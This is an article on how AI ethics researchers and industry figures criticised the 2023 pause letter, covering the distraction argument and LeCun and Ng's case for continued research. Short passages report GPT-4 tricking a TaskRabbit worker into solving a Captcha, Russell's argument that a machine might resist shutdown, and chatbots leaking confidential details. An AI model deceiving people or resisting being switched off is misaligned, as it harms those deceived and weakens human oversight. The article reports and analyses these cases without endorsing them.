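# Criticism of the 2023 AI Pause Letter by AI Ethics Researchers and Industry Figures

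## What the letter asked for and who objected

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", known as the pause letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, then the strongest large language model on the market. Such models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter. No company paused, and if anything they sped up, as FLI's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* on the first anniversary (Aguirre, 2024).

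Two groups criticised the letter within days. The first was AI ethics researchers, who study present harms, the damage deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploited labour and false information. Their main objection, the distraction argument, is that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention or action away from those harms. The second was industry figures, above all Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who ran Landing AI. They thought the fears were premature and that a pause would do harm.

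### The demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is barely two pages long, excluding signatures. FLI first claimed that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could seriously endanger society and humanity. It then described an "out-of-control race" between labs to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. In four rhetorical questions, FLI asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

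The first two questions concern things that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could arguably already do or begin to do. The last two concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the footnotes, in the titles of cited works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, comes up once in the body of the letter, where FLI quoted OpenAI. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of training compute. FLI replied, "That point is now." Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and people often use it as a rough measure of the model's power.

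The central demand was a pause of at least six months in training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase the letter left undefined. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This demanding standard troubled even people who feared advanced AI. In the comments under *FLI open letter*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader refused to sign because no audit or protocol known at the time could prove a future system that safe. Another pointed out that FLI had asked for "at least" six months, so a signatory could be endorsing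 an indefinite pause.

FLI also asked developers to help policymakers speed up the governance of AI. The minimum list had seven items:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing resources
- watermarking and provenance systems, to help people tell real from synthetic material and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
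- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not ask for a halt to all AI research, and the letter said so. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated the point on 31 March, explaining that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the call applied only to "a very small pool of actors". Labs could go on making existing models more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. FLI's precedents for restraint were human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The FAQs added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules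 for resuming them.

### From 22 March to 7 April

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the news on the night of 28 to 29 March. FLI had circulated it under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) appeared in Time a minute after midnight in New York.

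An early draft of the letter mistakenly named "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to pause, and Wired quoted the line in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was not training GPT-5, and Wired updated its report to match the final text. A day after signing, Ken Holstein, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name. Other signatories stayed on but expressed reservations. Peter Stone of the University of Texas told Wired that existential dangers did not personally worry him, and that he wanted people to get some experience with current models before companies raced to build the next ones.

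The first prominent objections came on 29 March. Ng wrote on Twitter that a moratorium on "making A.I. progress beyond GPT-4" was "a terrible idea" (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). His wording was broader than FLI's, which covered only training runs above a certain power. On 31 March the ethics researchers published a joint statement and FLI published its FAQs. LeCun and Ng made their case together in an online broadcast on 7 April.

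The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) passed 1,000 signatures on the first night and 1,100 on 29 March. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by 31 March, and the institute's count for 5 May was 27,565. Part of that increase is probably a backlog, since the institute had stopped displaying new names while it checked them. The counter on the letter's live page stood at 31,810 in 2026.

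### The first footnote

FLI supported its opening sentence with the words "as shown by extensive research" and a footnote listing twelve works. The first work in the alphabetical list is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The footnote lists Mitchell as "Shmitchell", her pseudonym for the paper. Three Google employees also worked on it without being named as authors, according to chaiaeran in *AI Does Not Exist*. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and the paper led to both being fired, as VentureBeat recalled in *With GPT-4, dangers of ‘Stochastic Parrots’ remain, say researchers*.

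"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together by statistical likelihood, without understanding them. Readers supply the meaning themselves and so mistake fluency for understanding. The paper's main concern is the rush to build ever larger models. Training them uses a great deal of energy and money, and the people who suffer most from the environmental damage are seldom those who benefit. Text gathered wholesale from the web over-represents dominant groups and carries prejudices into the model, and when a dataset is too large to document, nobody can be properly accountable for its contents. Propagandists can also use the models to produce fluent text cheaply. The paper urges researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before training, to choose and document their data carefully, and to look for ways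 to improve models other than making them larger. It also warns, in a passage that the blogger Willison (2023) quoted two weeks before the letter came out, that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms".

Both the paper and the letter criticise a race towards bigger models, and the paper's authors later said that they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking. But Bender immediately objected to the letter's citation of the paper. She wrote on Twitter that the risks and harms "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", but about the concentration of power in the hands of people, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

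Max Tegmark, the physicist who is FLI's president, defended the citation to Reuters, saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. But Bender and her co-authors would not endorse that sentence. Their paper supports the claim that language models can do serious damage to society, but not the claim that these systems have "human-competitive intelligence", because a large part of its argument is that they only look intelligent. FLI could have avoided most of the quarrel by citing the paper only on the dangers of large language models.

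A second cited researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had a related complaint. She had co-authored a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her work is closer to FLI's concerns than Stochastic Parrots is because it links AI to existential risk, but the danger it describes comes from present systems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by it.

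The four researchers credited on Stochastic Parrots responded on 31 March with a statement hosted by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They said that the letter steered attention away from real and present harms, and they attributed its priorities to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Some press reports then wrongly placed all four at DAIR. In *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, Coldewey (2023) wrote for TechCrunch that they worked together there and that Google had pushed all of them out. In fact, Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, and Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Bender was never among the employees Google dismissed.

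Some of the letter's opponents still thought AI was dangerous. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, counted Geoffrey Hinton among the critics. Hinton had left Google that spring to warn about the technology he had helped to create, but he doubted that a pause made sense when the research would continue in China.

### False names and Musk's motives

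FLI's sign-up form put names on the public list before anyone had checked them, so pranksters were able to add fake signatures. The names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top before the embargo lifted. Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that FLI had removed the fakes and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared. The list also included the rapper Ja Rule and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled "People's Republic". LeCun's name was also forged. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he wrote in a tweet that he later deleted, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*.

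FLI stopped showing new signatures, at first citing "high demand". It later explained in its FAQs that the early leak had let people add names "incorrectly and maliciously" before it was ready. The leak explains the timing but doesn't excuse a form that posted names unchecked. LessWrong readers who had run an earlier petition said they had read each name before posting it. Still, the fakes are weak evidence about the letter's real support. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that FLI said it had verified the notable signatories through direct contact.

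Elon Musk's signature was genuine, and it raised questions about the funding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Vice reported that Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the Musk Foundation's contribution for 2021 at about $4.2 million and called the foundation FLI's largest listed donor. Reuters also first described the foundation as the primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The correction was justified, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave far more in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts his gift at $665.8 million, roughly 160 times the Musk Foundation's that year. FLI's *Finances* page calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says that he has no part in its decisions. The only donor who does have a part is Jaan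 Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who sits on the five-member board.

Musk also had a history with OpenAI, the company that a pause would have hit first. He co-founded it in 2015 and was its biggest early donor, broke with it in 2018, and later attacked its turn to profit and its deal with Microsoft. Inquirer's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* noted rumours from February 2023 that he was planning a rival to ChatGPT. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering professor Spinellis widened the charge beyond Musk, arguing that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would hold OpenAI in place while other companies, many of them employers of signatories, caught up.

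Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious". He told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and said, "This is not about one company." FLI argued in its FAQs that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that the leading labs probably wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going.

The suspicion about Musk's plans was sound, since he went on to run a competing AI company, but it is a weak explanation of the letter. FLI's staff wrote the text, and Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected companies to stop either. Both men spoke after the pause had failed, which makes their remarks weaker evidence, but a delay that nobody expected would have been a poor way to hold back a competitor. Arvind Narayanan,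 a computer scientist at Princeton, had nearly the opposite suspicion, that the letter exaggerated what the models could do and that the companies it was supposed to restrain would profit from the hype.

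## The ethics researchers' case and the claim of distraction

### The statement of 31 March

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, and said they had proposed them in Stochastic Parrots. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and turned the discussion towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

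The ethics researchers blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI systems already in use. They said FLI broadly shares a vision in which people become radically enhanced "posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Even if that describes FLI, it does little to weaken the letter, which made no appeal to distant generations. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within their own lifetime has an ordinary reason to worry about it, and most of the signatories later interviewed for research did not expect an apocalypse.

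The four researchers said FLI had not addressed three ongoing harms. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information ecosystem. Power is becoming concentrated among a few people, which worsens social inequality.

The charge of omission, taken literally, is only partly right. The Future of Life Institute asked whether machines should flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and it proposed watermarking as a remedy for synthetic media. It also asked about job losses, wanted liability for harm that AI causes, and objected to leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is at least a complaint about who holds power. The researchers were correct about exploited workers and data theft. FLI wrote nothing about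 the people who label data and filter toxic text, or about the artists and writers whose work companies use for training. Nor did it mention discrimination, which is a large part of Stochastic Parrots. It presented even propaganda as a choice still to be made, although synthetic text and images were already circulating.

Gebru and her co-authors objected to the phrase "digital minds" because of its effect on responsibility. They wrote that inflated, humanlike descriptions of automated systems deceive people into imagining a sentient being behind the output. People then trust systems like ChatGPT too readily and credit the software with actions for which its builders should answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about perception, finding that fluent language strongly encourages people to infer a mind, even when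 they know they are dealing with a computer. The paper also suggests a way to keep the point about responsibility without playing down what the software can do. It uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while people set its objectives and limits. The builder of such a tool can be liable for damage that nobody intended. FLI had also asked for liability, so the two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggests.

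The statement's only footnote concerns eugenics. FLI had written that society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" and gave eugenics as one example. The researchers pointed out that eugenics is a real and harmful practice, with roots in the nineteenth century, that continues today. They were right about the wording. Governments forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics, so its catastrophic effects were not just potential. The mistake doesn't affect the case for a pause, but it made it easier to believe that FLI cared more about imagined harms than about real ones.

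The researchers first called for transparency, saying that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media and that organisations building these systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe and accountable for what the tools produce. They agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

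They also rejected FLI's talk of giving society time to "adapt". They saw the race to build bigger systems as a series of profit-driven decisions that regulation can change, so the public can decide more than how fast it goes. This is the most substantial disagreement between the two texts. A pause in training larger models would have left ChatGPT, its training data and the pay of the people who cleaned it up as they were in March 2023. FLI's other proposals, such as auditing and liability, could have reached existing products, but almost nobody was arguing about those.

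### Other objections and FLI's reply

Speaking for herself, Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and so promoted priorities that benefit FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Bender welcomed the letter's question about propaganda, but on Twitter she called the questions after it "unhinged" hype that helps the systems' builders sell them.

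Dori-Hacohen, who studies how present-day AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human level, told Reuters that some very important non-existential risks don't get "Hollywood-level attention". She also thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed. Civil society groups had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought it, and the company was about to charge researchers for data that her lab needed to study the problem.

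Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was worried about market power and expected Google and Microsoft to dominate the American market. She also thought that many creative workers might lose their jobs, and said that companies were overstating what their products could do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had warned companies about such false claims a month earlier.

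Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are three of the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had picked a speculative version and ignored the one already hurting people:

- **Misinformation.** Spreading propaganda is harder than writing it, they argued, and they had seen no prominent use of open models for the purpose. The real problem was people relying on false output. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
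- **Labour.** They did not expect AI to take all the jobs, but they did expect it to move power from workers to companies. Workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour.
- **Safety.** Existing models had security holes. Users had extracted confidential details from almost every chatbot on the market, and attackers might use an assistant connected to other software to steal personal data or shut systems down.

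Narayanan and Kapoor called this mixture of criticism and exaggeration "criti-hype". They said fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy, and OpenAI had used that excuse when it withheld details of GPT-4. They wanted governments to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection law, application by application. Techdirt reported that Narayanan went further on Twitter, where he called FLI's fears valid in the long term but said that people had repeatedly and "strategically deployed" them to draw attention away from present harms. The essay contains no evidence for this accusation about motives.

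Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported the criticism, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded by pointing to its FAQs. There, FLI said it was "absolutely not" unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers, weaponisation and environmental damage, and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also cited its support for the EU's AI Act and for the FTC's action on misleading claims.

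FLI's later work makes it hard to argue that the organisation ignores present harms. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, calling for American policies on both current and future harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. But the pause letter could still have drawn other people's attention away from present harms, even if FLI cared about them.

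### What Gebru and Bender have argued since

Neither Gebru nor Bender has softened her criticism. Gebru signed a later open letter, described in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, whose signatories complained that technology executives and their publicity departments had defined media coverage of AI's risks for far too long. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, because it has no defined purpose to test it against. The Center for Genetics and Society reprinted their abstract, in which they also trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. The argument about testing is the more useful of the two, because an idea's origins don't settle whether it is dangerous to pursue, but an engineer who cannot specify what a system is for will struggle to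 certify it.

Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, develops that argument with the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. She says older speech recognition systems made mistakes but did not invent passages of text. Whisper has turned a remark about a necklace into a sentence about a man with a knife who killed people, and doctors have used it to transcribe notes on patients. She attributes such failures to the attempt to build one giant model for everything, a "machine god". Instead, she would like small organisations that build tools for particular tasks to share data and offer customers a single point of access. One such organisation is Te Hiku Media, which works on the Māori language in New Zealand. DAIR is building its own small computing cluster for the same reason. Gebru puts the cost at $400,000, compared with almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services.

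Bender has mostly written and broadcast with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. Their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They fairly complained that OpenAI would not describe GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not test its claim that the model solved problems it had not seen before. Their comparison of language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls has aged badly, but their points about wrongful arrests and wage theft don't depend on it.

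In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Tegmark among the speakers. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) were dismayed that a politician known for defending workers had mentioned labour and data centres but then spent most of the event on loss of control. Hanna's main objection was the same as in 2023. She said that talk of autonomous systems was "displacing accountability" by excusing the people who decide which critical systems to connect to AI.

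### Public concern

"Distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms after hearing about extinction, that governments and funders neglect those harms, or that companies benefit from the change of subject. Each claim needs different evidence, and researchers have directly tested only the first in experiments.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They preregistered the hypotheses and methods for all three. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in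 content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. That rating also rose in Study 1, by 0.18 points, though the rise in Study 3 was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

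One result pointed towards distraction. In Study 2, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjustment was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. Study 3 had more participants, and each of them rated every statement, whereas Study 2 had used one statement per category. The difference in Study 3 was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. The drop in Study 2 was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

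The experiments are good evidence against a crude version of the claim, in which one frightening headline makes people stop thinking about discrimination. They cannot rule out a slower effect from years of coverage, and by 2024 the participants had already lived through a year of it. More importantly, participants can rate every danger highly without choosing between them, while ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. A survey of the public will therefore not show whether existential risk crowds out present harms in a parliament or a grant committee.

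### Governments and funders

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim laws at future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They judged the argument "largely unsupported".

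Their evidence on lawmaking is mainly American. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also deny that attention is always zero-sum, since worry about extreme risks can make people look harder at AI in general. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing about existential risk, so a government with limited resources might have to choose between the two.

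Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at FLI, which is a reason to look closely at its examples. The examples are real but few, and they date from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 167 papers on large general-purpose models and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, affecting individuals, societies and the natural environment. They then contrasted this literature with two international initiatives of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they argue gave priority to speculative catastrophes. They call this contrast a "visibility gap". Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms. It is much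 weaker evidence about the initiatives' priorities, because they did not analyse the two agendas as systematically as the papers.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that the UK summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution. The analogy assumes the point in dispute, because people at climate summits already agree that warming is happening.

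Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as a law informed by critical scholarship and focused on present harms. This goes too far, because the Act also has rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, though most of it concerns uses such as hiring and policing. Bender and Hanna recalled that one of the nine AI forums Chuck Schumer organised in the US Senate in 2023 was entirely about existential risk. They cited it to show that senators had given the subject plenty of attention, but the other eight forums had other themes.

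The case for distraction is stronger on funding. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then helped to lead the Senate forums. Loi and colleagues attribute this priority to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive now. They are right that this reasoning would justify neglecting present harms, at least for someone who accepts it. But they give no figure for spending on present harms, before or after 2023, so they show that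 alignment research is well funded but not that anyone else lost out. Some of these donors might never have paid for research on discrimination.

AI safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), ethics researchers mostly study bias, fairness and the social effects of deployed systems. They also write far more about labour and the environment than safety researchers do, while only safety researchers use the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. Because the two groups seldom work together, they are probably not taking many researchers from each other, although they may still compete for the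 same grants and hearings.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" came to mean only preventing future catastrophes. Projects on present harms would automatically lose priority, and governments would leave the people who understand those harms out of safety discussions. A narrow definition could plausibly cause distraction in this way without anyone intending it, though this would be fairly easy to avoid.

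### Advantage to companies

Loi and colleagues think the focus on extinction suits AI companies because it costs them nothing in the near term. The companies' profits continue unless AI gets out of control, at which point profits no longer matter. The companies can also look responsible by funding safety research. Bender and Hanna give the example of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They call the commitments toothless and say that these hinted at theoretical dangers instead of real ones.

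Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal story. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so by playing down risks. Telling politicians that a company's product might kill everyone is also a risky way to avoid regulation. This last argument is good, but it is strongest for binding rules on the most powerful models, because a company could welcome vague talk of distant catastrophe and still fight any specific bill.

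The companies' interests have also become less uniform than the critics suggest. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, warned progressives against an alliance with effective altruists, the philanthropic movement behind much of the funding for work on existential risk. She said that these donors were spending heavily on congressional primaries and were in open conflict with the technology industry's right wing. She meant this as a criticism of the donors, but it complicates the idea that fear of extinction mainly serves the industry, because part of the industry was by then fighting the people who spread that fear.

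## LeCun and Ng's case against slowing research

Like the ethics researchers, LeCun and Ng complained that the pause letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted people from present harms. But LeCun and Ng wanted research to continue at full speed, while the ethics researchers wanted regulators to curb the race towards ever larger models.

LeCun and Ng gave their reasons on 7 April 2023 in a YouTube broadcast called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. The following week, Ng (2023) summarised the case in his newsletter, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. He called the letter's premises sensational and argued that a pause would delay valuable inventions while achieving little. He also thought a pause was unworkable without government intervention, which would be worse still. He accepted that AI had problems with bias,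 job losses and concentrated power. He also thanked Bender for her line-by-line criticism of the letter, although Stochastic Parrots, which she co-wrote, had warned against building ever larger models.

### Decades away

LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every area of human intelligence within the next few decades, but he thought GPT-4 was nowhere near that level. He said that people mistake fluent language for intelligence. A system that learns almost entirely from text, he argued, understands the world only superficially and can't really plan, and at best reproduces plans it has already stored.

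Ng talked of AGI taking another 30 to 50 years. A six-month pause is 1% of 50 years, and he could not see how it would help. If AGI is five years away, the same pause is 10% of the remaining time, so this argument depends almost entirely on the forecast.

LeCun supported the forecast by comparing machines with people. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had a car that could drive itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and no robot could. Language models, he added, learn from about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 22,000 years. At 250 words a minute, the sum works out:

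- 250 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 120,000 words a day
- 120,000 words × 365 days = 43.8 million words a year
- 1 trillion words ÷ 43.8 million = about 22,800 years

The figure shows that these models learn language far less efficiently than people do. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 220 million by the age of 20, so the model needs roughly 4,500 times as many. This comparison leaves out everything that children learn from sight, touch and movement. It also doesn't measure how capable the model is after training, and a model that learns inefficiently could still be formidable after the equivalent of 22,000 years of reading. The developer needs the extra computing time only once, to train the model, and can then run many copies of it.

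### Seat belts before cars

LeCun considered it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before researchers had a blueprint for a system with at least a chance of reaching that level. He compared it to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist, or a safe jet engine before someone has invented the aeroplane. He did not expect the blueprint to resemble text predictors like GPT-4. He argued that future systems would be much more controllable because designers would give them objectives in line with human values. He found it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be clever enough to give it good objectives.

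LeCun also did not expect machines to want power. He and Tony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from being a social species, and that an AI system would not have it unless its designers put it there.

LeCun pointed out that early cars had bad brakes and no seat belts, and that manufacturers and governments made them safer over time. An obvious reply is that AI safety work may need a head start. Cars could be improved gradually because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it. If a dangerous AI system takes five years to build and the methods for controlling it take ten, waiting for a blueprint before working on safety means starting too late. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that it might be wrong about AGI arriving sooner than many expected, but thought the possibility of being right was reason enough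 to prepare.

LeCun and Ng both supported safety work on existing AI systems but objected to planning for systems that had not yet been built. Ng said in the broadcast that putting more effort into safety would be more constructive than a blanket pause, and he praised the progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT in reducing toxic output. LeCun agreed.

Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted about the letter, has long argued that a machine could resist people without any urge to dominate them. Almost any goal gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. LeCun answers that designers can also build in obedience. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reliably give a system the objectives they intend.

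### Products and research

LeCun told viewers that the call for delay smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products that reach the public, as they regulate drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but to leave research and development alone. Research, he argued, produces the knowledge that makes products safer. He said that if a small trial showed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product. Ng added that nobody can recall an escaped virus, but governments could make companies shut down their servers relatively quickly.

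LeCun's distinction between research and products weakens his own argument. He also said that OpenAI had stopped doing open research and that GPT-4 was product development. If so, the pause would have applied largely to work he was willing to see governments regulate. His comparison with drugs doesn't help his argument either, since regulators control human trials long before a drug goes on sale.

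A model can also do harm before it becomes a product. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs gave two warning signs. In 2022 researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. OpenAI's own documentation described how GPT-4, when prompted, could trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. Ng still holds much the same position on what to regulate. In March 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) called for limits on harmful applications and backed a White House proposal to override state laws that restrict AI development.

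Their remaining argument was that a pause would sacrifice benefits. Ng said that a model better than GPT-4 would improve education, health care and coaching. (VentureBeat credited these remarks to LeCun.) He was right that delay would sacrifice some benefits, but FLI's proposed pause would have left GPT-4 on the market, so people could have kept using it to build tools for schools and hospitals. They would have lost six months of improvement in the underlying model.

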